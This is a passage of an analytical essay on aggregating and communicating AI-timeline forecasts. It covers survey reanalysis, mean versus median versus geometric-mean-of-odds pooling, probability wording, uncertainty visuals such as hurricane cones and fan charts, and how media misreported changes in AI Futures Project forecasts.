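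The survey assigned question versions at random, so different kinds of people choosing different versions can't explain gaps this large. Many researchers probably have no settled forecast and work one out when asked, in which case the question partly shapes the answer. "Researchers expect this by 2047" suggests a firmer opinion than the survey found.

### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

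Averaging the years directly would have let a few extreme answers dominate the result. Some people answered "never", which the survey's analysts recorded as 100 million years. The median wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years, which fewer than one "never" in every hundred answers would be enough to produce. When we average probabilities instead, someone who answers "never" adds a probability of zero for each year.

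The fitted curves don't always match what people said, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of someone who put the chance at 90% within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, or odds of about 5,000 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. He tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but they hardly changed the combined forecast, because only a minority of the original fits were bad and averaging over hundreds of people diluted them.

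### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski also made three larger changes. He combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and showed how widely individual forecasts varied. The table compares his combined forecast with his recalculation of the earlier ones. (His date for all occupations is 2110, a little earlier than the published 2116.)

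| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He combined the two questions because people will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and they tend to pick the earlier one. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and 13 gave neither.

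That is a good reason to stop quoting 2047 alone, but a combined date of 2073 hides the 69-year gap, which is the best evidence in the survey that the answers are unstable. If respondents understood the two questions differently, for example by counting physical work only under occupations, the combined date doesn't correspond to any particular milestone. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues had already combined the two answer formats, which also gave very different results. But those formats clearly asked about the same event, and it's less clear that the two wordings did. A report can give both dates in only a few more words.

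Switching from mean to median matters at least as much as combining the questions, and we can use the table to separate the two effects. By 2110, the mean forecast gives an 80% chance for tasks and 50% for occupations, so the equal-weight average is 65%. Adamczewski's median forecast reaches 80% in 2103. In 2048, the mean forecasts are just over 50% for tasks and a little under 20% for occupations, which average to about a third, while his forecast gives 20%.

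His headline forecast of 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103 would have been roughly 34% by 2048 and 65% by 2110 if he had combined the questions but kept the mean. In his suggested summary, he calls automation by 2048 "unlikely", which fits 20% better than 34%. He acknowledges that he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly for a mathematical convenience.

He is rightly much more confident about showing the spread of opinion. The middle half of the individual forecasts gave full automation between a 1% and a 60% chance of being feasible by 2048. So a quarter of the experts were almost sure it wouldn't be feasible by then, and another quarter thought it more likely than not. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. The researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of when AI could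 do all tasks differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

The narrow band around the combined forecast in the original chart is a 95% confidence interval for the average. It shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the spread of opinion. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, and Grace and colleagues attributed this to more people taking part, not to greater agreement. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

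A combined forecast can also describe a view that hardly anyone holds. For all occupations, Adamczewski found that one large group gave a chance near zero for 2080 and another gave a chance near 100%. As with a forecast that has two peaks, an average close to the middle then reflects the sizes of the two groups.

Replacing the median year with two points is a clear improvement, because "20% by 2048, 80% by 2103" can't be mistaken for a prediction of one year. For readers who need something simpler, he suggests saying that automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That version is worse because it leaves out the percentages. Readers can't tell that the range has only a 60% chance of containing the date, or that the forecast gives a 20% chance of a date before 2048.

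### Three ways to combine probabilities

The choice between mean and median is easier to judge with three people. Ana, Ben and Clara have medians of 3, 15 and 30 years, and the same log standard deviation of 0.8 as before. Ana gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived by 1 January 2030, Ben gives 2.2% and Clara gives 0.2%.

The mean of these probabilities is 17.5%, and the median is 2.2%. The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. We turn each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the odds together, take the cube root because there are three experts, and turn the result back into a probability:

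- The odds are 1, 0.0226 and 0.0020.
- The cube root of their product is 0.0357.
- The combined probability is 0.0357 / 1.0357, or 3.4%.

Repeating this for every date gives three complete forecasts.

| Rule | Chance by 1 January 2030 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 17.5% | December 2028 | May 2039 | August 2079 |
| Median of probabilities | 2.2% | May 2032 | January 2042 | October 2068 |
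| Geometric mean of odds | 3.4% | June 2031 | October 2037 | April 2053 |

With the same individual forecasts, the choice of combining rule moves the combined median by more than four years and changes the chance of arrival within three years by a factor of eight. A government that planned its safeguards around an early percentile would plan for very different dates depending on which of the first two rows it used.

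**The mean of probabilities** is right if one of the experts has the correct forecast and we have no idea which. The calculation is then the same as combining scenarios by their weights, with each expert weighted one third. The mean chance for 2028 plus the mean chance for 2029 also equals the mean chance for the two years together, which isn't generally true of the other rules.

The mean changes little when a small probability becomes even smaller. In an example from Adamczewski, one person gives 10% and another gives 1%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the second person lowers their forecast tenfold, to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

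**The median** protects against wild answers, since one person can't move it far by claiming to be certain. It also gives the same forecast whether we take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability, because at least half of the experts give at least a 30% chance by 2040 exactly when at least half of them reach 30% by 2040. This persuaded Adamczewski to favour the median, and it means that the band on the economists' chart is a median forecast too.

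This protection has a drawback, because the median can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. Ben is always in the middle, so his forecast is the median, and it would stay the median even if Ana moved her date to next month. For the tasks, occupations and jobs that Adamczewski charted, the median gave lower chances than the mean at first and higher ones later, so it always looked more confident. The minority may also turn out to be right. Soon after the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the programming test. The median expert hadn't expected that score until 2030, whereas a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by then.

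**The geometric mean of odds** makes most sense if extreme forecasts come from people with good reasons for them. If a new result doubles each expert's odds, it also doubles the combined odds, so we can combine the forecasts before or after the news. The rule gives the earliest median in the table because Ana is so confident. She gives odds of 18 to 1 that the milestone will arrive within 11 years, while Clara gives only 8.5 to 1 against and Ben about 2 to 1 against.

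But a single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, whatever the others are. Many people in the AI Impacts survey answered exactly 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use the rule unchanged. He tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones. When he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%, the result was close to the ordinary mean. Other limits gave very different results, and he had no good way to choose which limits to use.

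The mean seems the best default for a survey of strangers whose reasons nobody has checked. It keeps the early and late minorities in the forecast, and researchers don't have to decide which extreme answers to believe. Researchers should name the rule they use, and if another reasonable rule would move the median by several years, they should report that median too.

### The latest answers

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, so the wording still shifted the date by 56 years. About 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading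 AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it recruits from.

A date 18 years ahead falls within the 15 to 25 years that forecasters have long tended to give for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the 2047 date in the previous survey reflected this tendency or real evidence. The tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the same survey gave a date 45 years away in 2016.

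The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast is more recent, from April and May 2026. Its conditional median was 2050, with a range of 2039 to 2065. That range covers the middle half of a typical expert's own forecast, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and a further 19% in three to five years. These are shares of people, so they don't mean that anyone gives AGI a 66% chance within five years. The answers are also a little odd, because 52% of the researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18%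 must therefore believe both this and that AGI is already here or less than about five years away.

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | The panel agrees that AGI is commercially available | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
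| Cybernews survey, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 47% of people say it exists or will within two years |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Some of these differences come from the milestones, which range from matching a well-trained person to outperforming everyone at everything. But the choice of forecasters matters even when the milestone is the same. The forecasters in Epoch AI's study were mostly people who followed AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on social media or through its newsletter. Most of those with any experience in AI had five years or less. They forecast the same "every task" milestone as the AI Impacts researchers, at around the same time, and half of them expected it by 2030. Neither group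 is a random sample of people who understand AI, so collecting more answers from either wouldn't make the two dates agree.

One option is to give more weight to the forecasters who have predicted AI progress best. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies overestimated it only slightly. This record is a reason to take early dates more seriously, but it is a weak basis for exact weights, because it covers a single run of fast progress, in which anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have scored well.

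Agreement among forecasters counts for less when they rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but they work together and had all just read METR's estimate for Anthropic. If that estimate is wrong, they will probably all be wrong in the same direction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many people who worry about AI takeover once thought the worst dangers were perhaps a decade away and now expect them within a few years. It adds that this community is still small and that others strongly dispute many of its assumptions.

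All three surveys in the table came before METR's report of 5 November, so they can't show whether AI researchers more widely have also changed their minds. The largest is also two years old. Averaging its estimate of 2042 with the AI Futures Project's forecast wouldn't give an up-to-date view of the field, because it would combine old answers with the newer views of a few colleagues.

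## What readers take from a date, a phrase or a chart

A forecaster can choose the right summary and still mislead readers if they infer a different probability than the forecaster meant. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people understand AI timelines, so any advice for AI forecasters has to draw on experiments with climate reports, official statistics and hurricane warnings. The findings about words are safer to apply than those about charts, because "likely" and "could" are the same words whatever the subject.

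### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, said about 65%. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

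Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to prevent this.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Kent kept "possible" off the scale and reserved it for important events whose odds the analysts couldn't estimate. He treated "could", "may" and "might" the same way. He also wanted to ban phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility", because the adjective implies odds without specifying them.

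Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted his rules. They thought the rules gave language a false precision, and pointed out that many readers would miss the careful distinctions anyway. Kent admitted they were right about the readers. A survey described in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

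### An official scale that readers don't follow

The IPCC also prints an official scale in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether it works. They gave 223 volunteers at an American university 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the scientists had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could also click to see the official scale, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside the phrase in every sentence.

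| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, volunteers read the extreme phrases as closer to 50% than the official ranges. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and the typical volunteer took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. Being able to look up the scale helped only slightly. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, but it only reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

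*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, that found the same thing. In all 25 samples, people's readings of the phrases were closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. Printing numbers beside the phrases brought the readings closer to the official meanings and made them more alike across languages. Budescu recommends always giving a range with the phrase, and a narrower one where the evidence allows, such as "likely (65–75%)".

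If readers of AI forecasts take probability phrases as closer to 50% than forecasters intend, they will misjudge the chance of early AGI most. When a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2028 and calls that "very unlikely", a typical reader may think the chance is one in three. The same reader would take "very likely by 2060" as weaker than the forecaster meant.

A vague milestone may further distort how readers interpret a word like "likely". In the 2009 experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one that stated a sea-level rise in metres. The sentences differed in other ways, so vagueness may not be the cause. But Budescu and colleagues advise scientists to define an event precisely before giving its probability, and "AGI" is much vaguer than "the most extreme hot nights".

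### What "could" leaves open

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given several dates for AGI in the past year. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he told Axios in December 2025 that it could be five to 10 years away (late 2030 to late 2035). By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, or possibly sooner. In October he told a *Wall Street Journal* magazine that it was two to three years away (late 2028 to late 2029).

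The headline uses the early end of that last range and adds "could", which is the reporter's word. The article's only direct quotes from Hassabis about the date are "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

"AGI could arrive by 2028" is true whether the chance is 1% or 95%, and Kent's scale assigns no odds to "could". The sentence would be a fair headline for the invented forecast, which gives a 13% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and even odds only by mid-2033.

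The range is more informative than the headline, but neither comes with a probability. Suppose Hassabis's waiting time is lognormal, with a median of about two and a half years and equal probability below and above his range.

| If "two to three years" has | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Chance of no AGI by October 2029 | 90% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the probability | 26% | 10% | October 2029 |
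| 50% of the probability | 37% | 25% | Spring 2030 |
| 20% of the probability | 45% | 40% | Summer 2033 |

The last row is a reasonable guess if he meant only that those 12 months were the most likely. Someone planning for AGI would want to know which row is closest to his view, and an interviewer could have found out by asking one more question.

Hassabis has also acknowledged he uses urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. The aim is respectable, but readers can't tell how much of "soon" is a forecast and how much is encouragement. If he gave a probability, they would at least have something to check.

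Other executives mix words that imply a probability with words that don't. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". "Most likely" might mean a chance above 50%, or only that no other two years were as likely. "Possibly" is weaker and doesn't imply a specific probability. "Almost certainly" is more useful because it means at least 87% on Kent's scale, and readers can check the forecast after 2030.

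### Ord's sentence for policymakers

Toby Ord, who argues for broad timelines, has suggested a way to explain them to people who don't think in distributions. He would say that leading forecasters "can't rule out" advanced AI coming before 2030 and think it will "probably" come before 2040. He said that he didn't yet know the best way to put it.

The sentence does well to give two dates instead of one and to use "probably", which is close to the word whose meaning people in Wark's survey mostly agreed on.

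"Can't rule out" is the weak part because it has the same problem as "could". In his own forecast in March 2026, Ord gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A minister who heard that forecasters "can't rule out" either event would probably think it much less likely than that, though nobody has tested this.

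The sentence also depends on what "it" is and who counts as a leading forecaster. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, so they don't think it will *probably* happen before 2040. Ord's own median was 2038, so he put the chance of it happening before 2040 only slightly above even.

Stating the probabilities as numbers fixes most of this. The sentence for the invented forecast could read, "There's about a one-in-four chance that this will happen before 2030, and about a three-in-four chance that it will happen before 2040." A policymaker can understand that, and notice the remaining one-in-four chance that it will happen later or never, without knowing what a percentile is.

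### Whether a range costs trust

Some forecasters may avoid ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether it does.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group saw the figure with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty around it and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

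| | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or its source, but the verbal caveat reduced both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, they found that ranges had a small negative effect on trust in the number, about a quarter the size of the caveat's, and almost no effect on trust in the source.

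In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some had seen a rate of 3.9%, and others had seen "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was a little less certain than the others did, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

In the third experiment, a range beside a central figure didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range on its own did. This modestly supports publishing a median with an interval instead of the interval alone. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, which may be because they didn't know what a normal range for unemployment was. Readers might do better with dates, since they know how long 30 years is, but a forecaster who is very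 unsure should probably say so as well as giving a wide range.

All of these experiments were about present or past facts, mostly from official sources. People may react differently to a forecast, especially one from a company that sells AI. Still, the results suggest that readers would lose less trust in a forecaster who wrote "2033, with an 80% chance of a date between 2028 and 2057" than in one who wrote "2033, but this is very uncertain".

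### The hurricane cone

The best evidence on how readers interpret charts comes from the National Hurricane Center's forecast cone, which millions of Americans see every hurricane season. The cone surrounds the most likely path of a storm's centre and widens as the forecast extends further into the future. Its width is set so that about two thirds of the agency's forecast errors over the previous five years would fit inside. The storm's centre therefore has about a one-in-three chance of leaving the cone.

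Many people misread the "Cone of Uncertainty", the graphic used to forecast a hurricane's path. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, reviewed 962 public comments about the graphic, along with interviews and newspaper archives, and identified several features that probably mislead people. Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online. Of these, 48% wrongly thought the cone showed every path the storm's centre could take, and only 18% answered all four true-or-false questions correctly.

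The sample was younger and better educated than Florida as a whole. Someone guessing at random would get each question wrong half the time and all four right 6% of the time, so the 48% could include a lot of guessing as well as firm misunderstanding. Either way, many residents of a state with frequent hurricanes couldn't say what the edge of the cone meant.

The edge of a shaded area on a map makes places just inside it look much more dangerous than places just outside. Witt and Clegg (2021) call this the containment heuristic in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*. A shaded bar for an 80% interval could easily have the same effect. In the invented forecast, the bar would start in September 2028. The chance of arrival barely changes there, from 8.4% in the 12 months before that date to 10.3% in the 12 months after, but a reader who treated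 the edge as a boundary would feel safe until then.

People also mistake the cone's width for the size of the storm. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed 179 students either a cone or a set of lines, each tracing one possible path. Of those who saw the cone, 70% said it showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the lines. This mistake may not carry over to AI timelines, because they don't represent physical space as a map does.

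Lines mislead people in a different way. In a second experiment, 43 students saw lines showing a sample of a storm's possible paths and chose which of two oil rigs the storm would damage more. The right answer was always the rig closer to the middle of the forecast. Students chose the farther rig in only 2% of trials when the closer rig was on a line, but in 44% when the farther rig was on one. They gave too much weight to the particular paths they saw.

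Like one of those lines, a detailed AI scenario may lead readers to think its dates and events are more likely than close alternatives. Showing several paths could help. In an experiment by Witt and Clegg, 19 students chose larger evacuation zones after seeing many moving storm icons than after seeing a cone. In a later experiment, still lines led to about as many evacuations as moving icons, which suggests that the number of paths mattered more than the animation.

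An AI forecaster could borrow this idea by drawing 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance. For the invented forecast, five dots would go before 2030, ten in the 2030s and four from 2040 onwards, with one set apart and labelled "never". Unlike a shaded bar, the chart has no edge for readers to misread and has room for "never". Some readers might still fix on a single dot, so it would be worth testing the chart on a few dozen people before publishing it.

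### The Bank of England's fan chart

Central banks also have to publish skewed forecasts, and the Bank of England has the best-developed convention for this. From 1993 it published its inflation forecast as a central path with a measure of the range around it, as Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998) explain in *The Inflation Report projections*. In February 1996 the Bank replaced this with a full probability distribution, drawn as a fan of shaded bands. The fan chart was still a staple of the Bank's quarterly report in 2023, according to *Unknown measures* (Bank Underground, 2023), a post on the Bank's staff blog.

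The distribution behind it is a two-piece normal, made from halves of two bell curves that meet at the same peak. If *m* is the peak, σ₁ the spread below it and σ₂ the spread above it, the density at inflation rate *x* is

*A* × exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / 2σ₁²) for *x* below *m*,

*A* × exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / 2σ₂²) for *x* above *m*,

where *A* = √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂), which makes the total probability 1. The central projection is the mode, *m*. The Bank states the skew as the gap between the mean and the mode, which is

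mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), or about 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁).

The chance of an outcome below the mode is σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂), so it is less than half when the upper side is wider.

In the Bank's August 2024 forecast, for example, the mode for inflation two years ahead was 1.7% and the mean was 2.0%, a skew of 0.3 points, according to MNI's *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024). That makes σ₂ about 0.38 points larger than σ₁. If we assume a σ₁ of 1.2 points for illustration, σ₂ is about 1.58 points, the chance of inflation below 1.7% is 43%, and the median is 1.94%.

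This distribution gives a 48% chance that inflation will be above the Bank's 2% target, but someone who saw only the central projection would expect inflation to be below it. The 48% figure hardly depends on the assumed spread, since bands half as wide would give 47%.

In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (1999), the economist Kenneth Wallis objected to the Bank's use of the mode. He pointed out that the Bank's goal was defined as average inflation over several years, which the mode underestimates. He also argued that choosing the mode implies that all errors are equally bad, whatever their size, which he thought unrealistic. He proposed a fan made of central intervals instead.

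AI forecasters can borrow the habit of stating the skew as a number, but the chart itself suits only quantities that have a value at every date, such as METR's time horizon. For the date of a milestone, the cumulative curve is better. The two-piece normal also has too thin a tail. With the same mode and mean as the invented forecast and a σ₁ of one year, its 99th percentile is a wait of 29 years. The invented forecast's 99th percentile is 61 years, even excluding cases in which the milestone never arrives.

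A central bank can also test its fan charts much sooner than an AGI forecaster can test a timeline. *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* compared 22 of the Bank of England's two-year-ahead forecasts with what happened. That is a small sample, especially since the forecast periods overlap, but someone forecasting the arrival of AGI gets only one result.

### Bernanke's review

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report* notes that critics had by then often called the Bank's fan charts confusing. In April 2024 Bernanke recommended dropping them because he thought their conceptual foundations were weak, the public took little notice of them, and the Bank could convey the useful information more directly. He also wanted the Bank to emphasize its central forecast less and publish alternative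 scenarios beside it, showing what would happen if some of the forecast's assumptions were wrong.

The Bank changed its approach gradually. Its August 2024 forecast still had a mode, a mean and a skew, and MNI suspected that the committee had found it hard to agree on them. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios with its forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

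Bernanke's criticism is a good reason not to rely on a fan chart to show the public how uncertain a forecaster is. It is a weaker reason to replace probabilities with scenarios. Unlike a fan chart, a scenario can explain why inflation might stay high or why AI progress might stall. But a minister who reads one scenario with AGI in 2028 and another with AGI in 2045 still needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive that early or that late.

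## Reporting how a forecast has changed

A report that a forecaster has changed their mind compares two forecasts, and the comparison can mislead even if both dates are reported accurately. It is fair only if both forecasts come from the same forecaster, predict the same milestone, use the same summary statistic and make the same assumptions. The dates also need to be of the same kind, either model outputs or the forecaster's own beliefs.

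Someone who quoted the invented forecast's mode one year and its median the next would report a four-year delay, from March 2029 to mid-2033, even though the forecaster's beliefs had not changed.

A new assumption can move the date almost as far. Suppose the invented forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the forecaster gives a 25% chance to a slowdown that would postpone the milestone until after 2050. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival by any date before 2050 is three quarters of the original figure, so it reaches 50% when the original curve reaches two thirds, in March 2037. If the forecaster had been publishing that date and then decided to assume no slowdown, their median would move almost four years earlier even though their views about AI had not changed.

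### Two forecasters' medians

The AI Futures Project is a good test of the rule because its members have published many forecasts. In January 2026, it listed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, by which it means TED-AI. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
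| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Over the whole period in the table, the two medians moved in opposite directions, and the gap between them shrank from 11 years to four. A journalist could report that the group was becoming more alarmed or less alarmed, depending on which author and which two rows they picked.

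The older entries in the list are harder to compare. The list gives Kokotajlo's median as 2030 for November 2020, but he was then forecasting a "point of no return", which need not come at the same time as AGI. His 2018 entry, 2070, is the group's guess at the median implied by a 30% chance by 2040. His listed median therefore falls by 40 years between 2018 and late 2020, but it is unclear how much of that was a change of mind.

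Lifland also couldn't recall exactly why his median had moved to 2038 by January 2024, or to 2035 later that year, though he thought spending time around people with shorter timelines was part of the reason. He remembered the 2025 changes better. His July revision was partly a response to corrections to the group's model, so some of it came from fixing mistakes rather than from news about AI.

### The January 2026 headlines

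In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relayed the *Guardian*'s article to Romanian readers, said that the date for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034.

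The old date in these articles was a mode. The new date came from a run of the model with Lifland's parameters, which the newspapers mistook for Kokotajlo's view. The two dates therefore differed in summary statistic, forecaster and kind of forecast. Anyone who compared 2027 with 2034 was also comparing dates for different milestones.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
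| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Old mode against the model's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The *Washington Post* also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted himself. These medians came from the right forecaster and were the right kind of forecast, but comparing a mode with a median still made the delay look too long.

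Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), a Hungarian report, described Kokotajlo as saying that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest". But his January forecast gave TED-AI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and AI that can automate coding should come before TED-AI. The phrase "at the earliest" presented a date near the middle of a model's range as the earliest possible one, and so ruled out the earlier arrival that his forecast allowed for.

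Kokotajlo made the correct comparison in his own post, which Antena 3 quoted. He wrote that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still.

Gary Marcus had made a related mistake in November 2025, when Kokotajlo was giving his median as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus announced that the scenario had been "officially" postponed and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. A median of 2030 puts the chance of arrival before then a little below half, so "probably" is just about defensible. But Marcus also said that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which runs until 20 January 2029. Kokotajlo's January forecast gave it a 28% chance of arriving by then (27% by the end of 2028), so he could agree with Marcus that this was less likely than not and still disagree about whether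 to prepare for it.

The group published its clarification on 27 January, three weeks after Qubit's report. It denied ever having been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, which the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied. It said that comparing its old mode with its new median was wrong "but tricky", since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. This concession is fair, because a reporter who saw the famous year from 2025 and a different one on the website would have had to search for figures that could properly be compared. The group also gave the modes and medians side by side and, as described earlier, changed whose parameters the website showed first.

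### April, August and November

The group's next revision is easy to follow. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each comparison has the same milestone, summary and author. (The group's December post had put Lifland's median at mid-2032, so his shift was either about a year and a half or two years, depending on the starting point.)

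The April post also gave reasons for the change. METR had released a new version of its time horizons, recent models had kept to the faster trend, and both authors had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. This figure is rough because the full model isn't based on a steady trend. Still, perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's revision came from lowering the requirement rather than from expecting AI to reach a given level of capability sooner.

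By August his Automated Coder median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. This step is harder to interpret because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also adopted the assumption of no deliberate slowdown. That assumption alone would have moved the date earlier for any author who had previously allowed for government intervention. The post doesn't identify which authors, if any, had allowed for it, so readers can't separate the effect of the new assumption from other changes in the forecasts.

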